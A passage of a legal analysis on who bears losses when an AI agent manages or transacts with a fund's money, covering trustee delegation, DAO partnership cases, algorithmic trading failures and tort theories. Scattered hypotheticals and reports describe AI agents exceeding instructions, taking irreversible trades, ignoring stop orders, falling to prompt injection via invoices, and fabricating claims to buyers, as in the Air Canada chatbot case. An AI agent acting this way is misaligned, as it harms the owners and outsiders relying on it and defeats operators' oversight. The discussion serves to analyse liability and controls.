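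In *AI and trusteeship*, Brown reaches the opposite conclusion about English law. The law assumes that delegates are legal persons, so AI can keep records or calculate entitlements but cannot exercise a trustee's discretion. Brown also argues that AI lacks the judgment for some decisions, such as whether to refuse the highest offer for a property because the bidder may be unable to pay. This argument is weaker because a language model can take a bidder's finances into account, and models keep improving.

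English trustees who delegate improperly must make good any resulting loss, according to the *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes*, but the appointment remains valid to protect outsiders. Trustees who delegate investment decisions must have a written agreement and a policy statement to guide the delegate.

Under section 22 of the *Trustee Act 2000*, trustees must keep the delegate's performance under review, consider whether to intervene, and do so if necessary. They can intervene by giving directions or revoking the appointment. How often they must review depends on what is reasonable in the circumstances, and the explanatory notes set no fixed interval.

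Speed is one of those circumstances. A quarterly review might be enough for a human manager who makes a few trades a month. The AI agent in (d) could make all forty trades in an hour, so the firm would need automatic alerts and a way to stop trading immediately. Revoking the AI agent's appointment means cancelling its key or session, which should work even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop.

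A review should also cover changes to the software. Palkowski recommends checking model updates and unusual results, and testing whether the system stays within its limits. If the developer replaces the model overnight, the trustee is relying on something it has never assessed. But an AI agent is easier to test than a human manager. The firm could give it a thousand invented invoices, some with an extra zero or hidden instructions, and see which ones it would pay.

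According to the abstract of a law review article on LexBlog, trustees who hire a human manager should ask whether the manager uses AI, because knowing this is part of choosing a manager with reasonable care.

### Other positions an operator may hold

A firm that manages investments for a fee is usually an investment adviser. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes it a fiduciary, and the SEC enforces that duty, including against managers with faulty models. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Act to cancel the advisory contract and recover what they paid under it, but not for damages. The members would therefore sue for the $30,000 lost in (b) under state law, for breach of contract or fiduciary duty.

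A custodian keeps assets safe and moves them only on proper instructions. It can't defend an unauthorised transfer by saying it looked like a good investment. If a broker moves securities on an order from someone without authority, Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code requires the broker to restore the customer's holding or pay damages. A custodian whose own AI agent transferred a customer's securities without any order would be no less liable.

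Company officers and directors owe their duties mainly to the company, so a claim for breaching them normally belongs to the company, not its shareholders. US courts are reluctant to second-guess an informed business decision. They can hold directors liable for failing to oversee the company, but in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, this requires bad faith, such as ignoring known warnings.

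Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that harm from AI agents is now foreseeable to directors, even if nobody can predict the particular mistake, because published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. They conclude that a responsible director could not approve an AI agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. They are also proposing a system that would provide these controls, but their point about foreseeability rests on ordinary negligence law. In Delaware, this argument would be more useful against the firm than against its directors, because carelessness falls short of bad faith.

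Finally, an operator may have no right to the money at all, as when a former employee has kept a copy of the key or the members have dismissed the firm. Such an operator may be liable for conversion, which means seriously interfering with an owner's rights by taking control of their property. An honest mistake is no defence. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a company that registered internet domain names gave one away after receiving a forged letter. A federal appeals court held that the company could be liable to the owner even if it had acted innocently.

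Suppose the members dismiss the firm on Monday. The firm receives the notice but leaves the AI agent running, and on Tuesday the agent spends $50,000 of the fund's tokens on a sensible investment. The firm could owe the members the full $50,000, because it no longer had the right to invest their property. Under the Power of Attorney Act, the firm would not have been liable if it had acted in good faith and without actual knowledge of the dismissal.

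Conversion is less useful in England. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords limited it to physical property, so an owner of crypto tokens would need another claim, such as breach of trust.

### Funds run by token holders

Some crypto funds are not run by a firm. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), token holders vote on how to run its software and spend its money, often without setting up a company. If they run a business together for profit, a US court may treat them as a general partnership, which can make each partner personally liable for the partnership's debts.

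The leading case is *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange and lost money, according to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). He sued Lido and several large investors that held the tokens, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. A company called Dolphin CL responded on Lido's behalf. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) reports that the company argued Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management".

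In November 2024, a federal court in California rejected that argument and allowed the case to continue against Lido and three of its investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. According to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), the court relied mainly on the argument that these investors had "meaningfully participated" in Lido. Token holders who use an AI agent could expect a similar ruling if they described their fund as autonomous software.

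The decision was preliminary, because the court had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true. Goldman notes in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that the case may still fail. The latest development listed in Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* is a law firm's January 2025 request to help lead the lawsuit.

The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO in 2022 for running an illegal trading platform. A federal court in California held that Ooki could be sued as an unincorporated association and allowed the CFTC to deliver the lawsuit through the help chat on Ooki's website. Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki, so the court entered a default judgment in June 2023 without any token holder contesting the CFTC's arguments. It ordered Ooki to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

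In a third case, closer to the fund example, thieves stole about $55 million from users of bZx, Ooki's predecessor, after tricking one of its developers into revealing private keys. The users sued for negligence. As Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* reports, a federal court held in 2023 that they had adequately alleged that bZx could be sued as a general partnership.

The courts have not settled which token holders count as partners. In *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, Matsumura and Hopkins read the decisions as implying that all of them might, including those who never took part in governance. Forming a company or other limited-liability entity would avoid most of this risk.

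Suppose the 400 members had no firm and had voted to install the AI agent themselves. If they counted as a partnership, creditors would normally have to use up its assets before pursuing the members. If the fund were empty, a buyer owed $30,000 could collect the full amount from one wealthy member, who could then seek $75 from each of the others.

Members who opposed the AI agent would have trouble recovering their own losses from those who voted for it, because in most states partners are liable to each other for gross negligence or recklessness but not for ordinary carelessness. The members who opposed it would therefore have less protection than if they had hired a firm.

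### Losing money without breaking a duty

A person who makes a prudent investment is not liable just because it loses money. Section 114 of the Power of Attorney Act states this expressly. Courts consider whether the decision was reasonable when the manager made it. As Palkowski explains, US trust law once judged each investment separately but now considers the whole portfolio. A risky token may be a reasonable part of a diversified fund if the mandate allows it.

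A breach of duty does not always lead to compensation. In *Nestlé v National Westminster Bank* (1993), an English case that Brown discusses, the bank misunderstood its powers as trustee and failed to review the investments. The beneficiary still lost her case because she could not prove that these mistakes had cost her money.

With an AI agent, it is less clear whose care the court should examine. The court could consider only whether the firm's staff chose, instructed and checked the agent carefully, or it could compare the transaction with what a careful human would have done. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* describes a proposal of the second kind by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who would treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judge them by objective standards.

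The choice could decide (a). If the firm had tested the AI agent thoroughly, its staff may have done nothing wrong, but a careful bookkeeper would not have paid $48,000 on an invoice for $4,800. Comparing the agent with a careful bookkeeper fits better with treating the payment as the firm's own act. It also prevents a firm from reducing its liability by replacing a bookkeeper with software.

### What the members can claim in (b) and (d)

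In (b), the members' agreement allowed only cash-like tokens, so the firm exceeded its authority when its AI agent bought the speculative one. On the tool view, the firm's care in choosing or testing the agent makes no difference. Without the breach, the members would have had $40,000 in cash-like tokens. They have a token worth $10,000 instead, so they can claim $30,000, plus whatever the cash-like tokens would have earned. At 4% a year, that would be $1,600 after one year.

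An exoneration clause could defeat the claim unless the firm had been recklessly indifferent. A single unexpected purchase would probably not prove reckless indifference. The members would have a much better case if the AI agent had already bought forbidden tokens twice and the firm had left it running unchanged.

In (d), every trade was within the mandate, so the members need to find another breach. If the AI agent bought a sensible range of assets and the whole market fell by 25%, they probably have no claim. But the agent may have put the entire fund into two or three similar tokens, which a prudent manager would not have done. If a properly diversified portfolio would have lost 10%, or $200,000, the members can claim the other $300,000.

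The members could also argue that the firm should have stopped the AI agent sooner. Each trade lost $12,500, so if the firm should have noticed the problem after ten trades, the remaining thirty account for $375,000 of the loss. The members could claim the full $500,000 if their agreement prohibited AI trading and the money would otherwise have stayed in cash.

The table leaves out interest and legal costs, and assumes that the firm has no other creditors.

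| | Members' claim | Firm can pay | Claim left unpaid | Members' final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Forbidden token | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| (d) Prudent trades in a falling market | $0 | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| (d) Too little diversification | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| (d) Firm should have stopped after ten trades | $375,000 | $100,000 | $275,000 | $400,000 |
| (d) Agreement prohibited AI trading | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

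In (d), proving a claim of $500,000 instead of $300,000 would help the members only if an insurer or another defendant could pay the difference, or if the members had to share the firm's $100,000 with other creditors in proportion to what each was owed.

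## How losses from algorithmic trading errors were allocated

Investment firms have let software trade without human review for decades, and some of it has lost large sums. These losses are the closest precedent for the bad purchases in (b) and (d), although most of the cases ended in a settlement with a regulator, which does not bind later courts. The errors at Knight Capital and Citigroup lost the firms' own money, while those at AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma lost clients' money.

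| | What failed | Loss | Who bore it in the end | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one server | More than $460 million | Knight and its shareholders | $12 million |
| Citigroup, 2022 | A typing error and missing limits | $48 million | Citigroup | About £62 million in the UK and €13 million in Germany |
| AXA Rosenberg, 2007–2009 | A coding error that managers concealed | About $217 million | The firm, which repaid its clients | $25 million, plus $2.5 million from its co-founder |
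| Two Sigma, 2021–2023 | Models that an employee could secretly alter | $165 million | The firm, which repaid its clients | $90 million |

### Knight Capital

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new code in late July 2012 on seven of the eight servers that split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the feature that counted those shares and never checked that Power Peg still worked.

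On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders set off Power Peg. In about 45 minutes it traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. By the time they stopped the orders, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

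Most of the trades stood, because only six stocks met the 30% threshold for errors that affect many stocks at once. Within days, a group of investors put $400 million into Knight in return for most of the company, so existing shareholders bore much of the loss.

Knight also paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its loss, in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC faulted Knight's controls. A second technician could have caught the missed server, but Knight had no procedure requiring a second check. Its systems had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders.

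Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### Citigroup

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares on 2 May 2022 but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The trader checked only the total on the screen, which was wrong because a data feed had failed. The software had used a price of -1 and displayed a total of -58,000,000, which looked right.

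A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the software allowed traders to override.

Automatic limits stopped most of the order, blocking $255 billion before trading began and suspending another $163 billion during trading. Citigroup's algorithm was also spreading its sales over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes. Nasdaq, which runs several Nordic exchanges, declined to cancel the trades there, and Citigroup bore the $48 million loss.

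The FCA found that a firm limit on the total value of a group of orders would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013. Its London system could block an individual stock order above $2 billion, but it had no firm limit on a group's total value. The fund in (d) also lacks one.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200. It started with 15% of the £480.8 million in revenue that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, then reduced this partly because Citigroup had improved its controls and agreed to settle. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, fined Citigroup another £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024). The PRA had repeatedly told Citigroup since 2018 that its trading controls were poor. It also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never checking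 how an order would pass through all of them.

The UK fines together exceeded the loss, whereas Knight's penalty was a small fraction of its loss. A firm therefore cannot predict its fine from the amount its software loses. Under the FCA's method, the fine depends heavily on revenue, so a small operator would probably pay little even after a serious failure.

Germany's financial regulator also fined Citigroup's German subsidiary €12,975,000, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024) reports that the subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring of its trading algorithms to London but remained responsible for them. A regulated firm that rents an AI agent from another company should likewise expect to remain responsible for it.

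### AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg managed money for pension funds and other large investors, using a computer model that chose investments largely without human involvement. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers made a mistake in April 2007 when they connected a new component for measuring risk to the one that built portfolios. Some of the risk figures were decimals and others were percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same scale. The model therefore gave too little weight to some risks, such as having too much money in one industry.

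An employee discovered the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. A senior official told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and not to fix it. Meanwhile, clients complained of losses and of having too much invested in certain industries, and the firm blamed market volatility. The firm corrected the error between September and November 2009 but did not tell clients until April 2010, after the SEC had announced an inspection.

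AXA Rosenberg repaid $216,806,864 to 608 client portfolios and paid a $25 million penalty. Its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry, according to the SEC. Investors who had sued the firm then agreed to settle for a further $65 million, which still needed court approval when Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) appeared. By June 2011 the firm managed $29 billion, down from about $70 billion at the end of 2009, partly because clients had left.

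The concealment lasted less than a year, but clients were repaid for the whole period of the error, including the two years when nobody at the firm knew about it. The SEC also found that the firm had not properly checked the programmers' work before using the new model. Clients therefore recovered losses caused by poor control alone, though through a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

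### Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a large US investment manager, repaid clients even though it had not hidden an error of its own from them. Its employees had recognised by March 2019 that weaknesses in how it protected its models could harm clients' returns, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In January 2025 it settled with the SEC and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

By then, one of its modellers had allegedly exploited the weaknesses. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Jian Wu secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his pay. Prosecutors also charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. He allegedly spent part of the money on a Manhattan apartment and changed the models again to hide what he had done, according to Foley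 & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025). He was a fugitive in September 2025.

The changes made some Two Sigma funds and accounts perform more than $400 million better than they otherwise would have, and others about $165 million worse. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to those that did worse. It could not offset their losses with the larger gains, because the gains had gone to different clients.

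Two Sigma was arguably a victim too, if Wu deceived it as the SEC alleges. That did not protect it, because it had known about the weaknesses for years. This weakens the position of the firm in (c), because prompt injection is a well-known weakness of AI agents. A firm that lets an agent read strangers' invoices and sign payments can hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

### Tyndaris and VWM

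An English court might have said more about AI trading systems in a dispute between Tyndaris, an investment manager, and VWM, a company owned by the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li. VWM let Tyndaris trade for it using K1, a system that analysed news and social media to predict movements in US stock futures. K1 started trading in late 2017 and lost about $20 million in one day in February 2018. VWM then stopped the trading.

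Tyndaris sued VWM for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, arguing that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do and had not tested it properly. Tyndaris denied this and said it had never promised a profit. The parties settled before trial, so no court decided who should bear the loss.

VWM had based its claim mainly on what people at Tyndaris said about K1 before the investment. A court can assess such a claim by comparing a sales presentation with the test results, without having to work out why the software made a particular trade. The members in (d) could make the same kind of claim if the firm had told them that its AI agent diversified the fund or stopped trading after heavy losses, and the agent did neither.

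### The duties behind the penalties

Knight's and Citigroup's errors mostly cost them their own money, but both firms also paid penalties because trading firms have duties to protect the market. In the US, the main duty comes from Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves, trade for a customer, or let a customer send orders under the broker's identification.

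- **Checks before each order.** The broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size.
- **Control by the broker.** These checks must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. With narrow exceptions, the broker cannot leave them to a customer.
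- **Yearly review and certification.** The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake but still treated it as a violation.

Neither the customer nor an AI agent that trades shares through such a broker can switch off these limits. But the rule mainly protects the broker and the market from sudden, obvious errors, and does little for a customer whose AI agent spends their savings on a terrible company at the normal market price. If the forty trades in (d) had been share purchases, the check for duplicates might have stopped some of them, but only if they were nearly identical and placed close together in time.

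The EU directive MiFID II puts similar duties on the firm that runs the algorithm, and the UK has kept much the same rules since leaving the EU. The FCA defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically decides things such as whether to place an order, when, at what price or in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that picks its own trades fits this definition.

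The firm must set limits on prices, values and volumes, monitor its trading in real time, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. It must test its systems before using them, and a designated senior manager must approve any substantial update. Each year it must assess its algorithms and controls and write a report on them. These rules cover only financial instruments, such as shares and derivatives, so many crypto tokens fall outside them.

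FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision, published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says it was the first of these annual reports to discuss the risks of AI agents. According to Deschamps Marquis's *FINRA's 2026 Report Addresses Emerging Trends and Current Practices*, the risks include an agent acting beyond what its user intended or revealing sensitive information. FINRA also warned that an agent's long chains of reasoning can make its actions difficult to trace. It encouraged brokers to develop supervision specifically for AI agents, and suggested they consider where a human should be involved and how to track what an agent does.

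The report makes it hard for brokers to argue that existing rules do not apply, though it creates no new ones. It reminds them that FINRA's rules are "intended to be technologically neutral", as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Providing Useful Tools* (2025). Brokers must therefore supervise an AI agent's work under the same rules as an employee's. FINRA also expects them to adapt their written procedures to the technology they use, according to DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025).

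### How far the pattern holds

These cases suggest three rules of thumb: most erroneous trades stand, the firm that sent the order pays its counterparties, and clients get their money back if the firm concealed the problem or had poor controls.

Cancelling the trades is the most reliable remedy, but it depends on the exchange's rules. In August 2013, a software error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to US exchanges. The exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the resulting trades, and Goldman lost $38 million, much less than if all the trades had stood. The SEC still fined it $7 million under the market access rule. An exchange that cancels trades when no rule allows it will usually lose in court, as happened in *Quoine*.

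The second rule of thumb held for Knight and Citigroup partly because they were trading with their own money. Neither could have refused to pay by blaming a technician or a typing error. In the fund example, the firm also cannot refuse to pay the sellers, but it pays them with the members' money. The sellers are paid whether or not the firm compensates the members, so this rule of thumb doesn't determine whether the firm must compensate them.

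Clients who want compensation have to rely on the third rule of thumb, which has the weakest evidence. The published cases make repayment look more common than it is, because regulators publish orders when they think a firm has done something wrong. If a careful manager's algorithm loses money, there is normally no order and the clients bear the loss. AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma could afford to repay everyone, and both had reasons to settle. Their cases show that regulators will press for repayment when controls were poor, but a court might want stronger proof that the poor controls caused the loss.

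All four firms in the table had some warning. Knight and Citigroup had suffered smaller trading errors, an employee at AXA Rosenberg had found the faulty code, and staff at Two Sigma had identified the weaknesses. Regulators cared much more about how the firm responded to the warning than about who made the original mistake. An AI agent's first small error is therefore important for its operator. If a firm loses $500 when its agent buys a forbidden token and changes nothing, it will be in a much worse position if the agent later spends $40,000.

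The Citigroup case also strengthens the members' argument in (d) that the firm should have stopped the AI agent sooner, because the FCA treated the same missing limit on total spending as the central failure. If a careful firm would have required a review after $200,000 of purchases, the members could blame the missing limit for $450,000 of the loss. They would still have to convince a court that a careful firm would have set such a limit and that the reviewer would have stopped the trading.

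### Where an AI agent differs

The software in these cases followed fixed code, so investigators could read it, find the fault and work out what would have happened without it. This is how AXA Rosenberg's clients got such an exact sum. An outside consultancy, Cornerstone Research, estimated how much extra risk the error had added to each portfolio every month, calculated the effect on returns, and assumed that the client would have reinvested the difference.

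A language model's behaviour comes from its instructions, other recent input and billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, so there is no faulty line of code to find. Because its choices vary from run to run, an expert trying to show what the AI agent in (d) would have done with better instructions might have to run it a thousand times and average the results, which the other side could dispute on many grounds. The agent's log may contain a reason for each trade, but that reason is not necessarily what led the agent to make it.

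This makes the cause and size of a loss harder to prove, but it interferes less with proving poor control. Knight and Citigroup paid penalties largely because of missing limits around their software. The limits around an AI agent, such as a spending cap or a list of approved tokens, are ordinary code, so an investigator can easily see whether they existed.

A firm under the EU rules would also have trouble explaining how its senior manager had approved a model update if the developer made it without notice. Knight's losses, by contrast, followed a change that Knight itself had made and could have tested.

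An AI agent can also be persuaded to make a bad transaction, and anyone who can get text in front of it can try. Traders have long misled conventional algorithms, but only through prices and orders, for example by placing orders that they intend to cancel. Checks on price and size do not help much, because they cover the order but not the reason for it. A list of approved payees would have been more useful in (c), as long as the AI agent could not add names to it.

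Finally, a small operator may have no broker between its AI agent and the market. A transfer from a crypto wallet goes straight to the network once the agent signs it, whereas an order for shares must pass through at least one firm with a legal duty to check it. The operator can set limits in the wallet, but no chief executive has to certify each year that they work. The operator can also usually raise or remove the limits, which Rule 15c3-5 does not allow a broker's customers to do.

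Small operators also have much less money. Knight raised $400 million in a few days and AXA Rosenberg repaid $217 million within months of its settlement, while the firm in the example has $100,000. A fine could leave the members worse off, because the money would normally go to the government. If a regulator fined the firm $20,000 after (d) and collected it first, only $80,000 would be left for the members, and the average member could recover $200 instead of $250.

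## Compensating outsiders whom the agent harms

The buyer in (e) owns no part of the fund, so the firm's duties to the members do not protect the buyer. The firm's AI agent told the buyer that a token was redeemable at par. Suppose the buyer believed this and paid the fund $40,000 for tokens that turned out to be worth $10,000. To recover the $30,000 loss, the buyer may have to rely on tort law, which compensates people for wrongs such as carelessness and fraud, whether or not they have a contract with the wrongdoer.

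### When an employer pays for an employee's wrong

Under a rule called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the injured person has to establish three things:

1. **An employee.** Section 7.07 defines an employee as a legal agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does the work.
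2. **A wrong by that employee.** If the employee did nothing wrong, the employer has nothing to answer for.
3. **Conduct within the scope of employment.** The employee must have been doing assigned work or something else that was subject to the employer's control. An independent course of conduct is outside the scope if the employee did not mean it to serve any purpose of the employer.

If a delivery driver carelessly hits a pedestrian while on a delivery, the employer has to pay, even if it chose and trained the driver well. It probably does not have to pay if the driver had borrowed the van on a Sunday to help a friend move house.

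Attribution and authority, not respondeat superior, determine whether a contract is binding. The doctrine also does not compensate an owner whose money the AI agent has lost. The members in (a) to (d) have to rely on the duties the firm owes them.

Courts usually justify the rule by pointing to the employer's control over its staff. An employer can also spread the cost of accidents through insurance and prices, while many employees could never pay. Another justification is that a business should bear the risks typical of its activities. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned wheels on the wall of a dry dock, which flooded the dock's tanks and damaged the dock. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic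 risk of having a ship there. The Restatement's test, which depends on the employee's purpose, might have led to the opposite result.

The rule does not normally cover independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do their work. A homeowner who hires a roofing company does not usually have to pay if a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by. Courts decide whether someone is a contractor by looking at the contract and at how much control the hirer had (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). A firm that rents an AI agent from the company that runs it could therefore argue that the company is a contractor. That argument is weaker if the firm writes the agent's instructions and can stop it at any time.

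### Treating the AI agent as an employee

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for applying respondeat superior to AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An employer must pay for the wrongs that its employees commit at work, however careful the employer was.
2. An AI agent is in much the same position as an employee, because a person or company gives it tasks and can guide and monitor it.
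3. An AI agent has no private life and no interests of its own, so everything it does is within the scope of its employment.
4. An AI agent is always judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay damages. Its victims can do little to protect themselves, whereas whoever controls it can train it, limit its use and buy insurance.
5. Whoever controls the AI agent should therefore pay for the harm it does, without any need to prove that they were careless.

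According to Lior, the designer or programmer may have more control than the operator while a technology is new, and the operator may have more once its use is widespread. If several people share control, Lior would let the victim recover the whole loss from any of them.

The main objection is that software cannot meet the second requirement of respondeat superior, a wrong by the employee. It cannot owe anyone a duty of care, so it cannot break one. Courts describe vicarious liability as passing the employee's liability on to the employer, but software has no liability to pass on. Changing the Restatement to recognise AI agents as legal agents, as Lior recommends, would not by itself solve this problem.

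Lior answers that the person in control would be liable directly, so nobody else has to be liable first. This makes the proposal coherent, but it also makes it a new form of strict liability (liability without fault), which a legislature or an adventurous court would have to create. O'Keefe (2025) instead proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, so that an agent could itself break a duty, but acknowledges that this would be a significant change in the law.

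### Judging the conduct without the intention

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) treat AI programs as technologies that people use, and hold those people responsible rather than the software. Because a program has no intentions, courts would judge its actions by an objective standard, much as they already judge a driver by what a reasonable driver would have done. If a legal rule requires intent, courts would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

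Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. For a transaction, this suggests comparing the AI agent with a reasonably careful person doing the same job with the same information. A careful salesperson would have read the issuer's terms before promising a buyer that a token was redeemable at par. If the AI agent made that promise without checking, it was not reasonably careful, and the firm would have to pay even if it had tested the agent thoroughly.

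Their own discussion of defamation points to a less demanding standard. They reject a comparison between a language model and a careless journalist, and prefer to ask whether the model's designers took reasonable steps to reduce the risk of false statements. Under that approach, a firm that had tested its AI agent well might not be liable for a rare fabrication. The comparison with a careful salesperson seems better suited to (e), because the firm put the AI agent in a salesperson's place and let it close the deal.

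Fraud is more difficult because it requires a person to know that a statement is false or be reckless about its truth, and nobody at the firm knew about the statement in (e). Ayres and Balkin would replace this requirement with one of reasonable care by the people who designed, maintained or deployed the program. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would still require intention but let courts treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, based on a list of factors. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of their argument, courts already infer a person's intention from conduct and attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. But when a court attributes knowledge to a company, an employee normally had that knowledge, and in (e) no employee did.

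### The operator's own carelessness

A victim can avoid most of these difficulties by suing the operator for its own negligence. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement, a principal is liable if its carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling a legal agent harms an outsider. An AI agent is probably not a legal agent, but ordinary negligence law also covers people who are careless with tools, so the analysis is much the same.

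Gabison and Xian argue that an operator can be negligent in selecting an AI agent or in supervising it. Negligent selection means choosing an agent, or giving it a task, without reasonable checks. Negligent supervision means failing to train or monitor the agent properly, which in their view includes failing to control which other AI agents it brings in. Riskier tasks require closer supervision, so an AI agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday.

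In (e), the firm may have been careless in choosing the AI agent if it never tested whether the agent invented facts about tokens. It may have been careless in instructing the agent if it told the agent to sell without providing the issuer's terms. It was almost certainly careless in supervising the agent if an earlier buyer had complained about the same false statement and the firm had changed nothing.

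Negligence also covers some harm that respondeat superior does not. Gabison and Xian describe a store that hires a man known for heavy drinking to make deliveries, and he assaults a customer at home. The assault may have nothing to do with his job, but the store can still be liable for sending him there.

Under negligence law, the victim has to prove carelessness, usually with evidence that only the operator has. Gabison and Xian suggest that if a system is too complex or opaque, courts may infer carelessness from the harm itself, which would make negligence work almost like strict liability. But courts normally draw this inference only when the accident would probably not have happened without carelessness. That is hard to say of AI agents, because even a well-tested one sometimes generates false information.

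| | Respondeat superior, if courts extended it to AI agents | The operator's own negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the operator | The operator controlled how the AI agent worked | The operator owed the victim a duty of care |
| What went wrong | The AI agent did something that would be a wrong if a person did it | The operator chose, instructed or supervised the AI agent carelessly |
| Scope of employment | The AI agent was doing its assigned work | No need to prove this, but the harm must have been foreseeable |
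| Cause of the loss | The AI agent's conduct | The operator's carelessness |
| Most useful evidence | Records of the transaction | Test results, instructions, logs and earlier complaints |

Respondeat superior can also apply under existing law if a human employee was careless. If an employee connected the AI agent to buyers without testing it, a buyer harmed by the agent can sue the firm for that employee's negligence. The buyer has to show what the employee did wrong, but not that the firm's managers were also at fault.

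US courts often refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. If the firm's AI agent dumps a token and the price collapses, other holders of that token will probably have no negligence claim. However, in many states, a business that carelessly gives false information to guide someone else's transaction is liable to a person who justifiably relies on it. Some states, including New York, also require a special relationship between the business and that person, which a single sale may not create.

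### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from a tribunal that hears small claims in British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking, but the airline's staff later said that customers could not. Moffatt claimed the difference between the two fares, which was $880 according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation*.

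Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website. Its wrong answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but he saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

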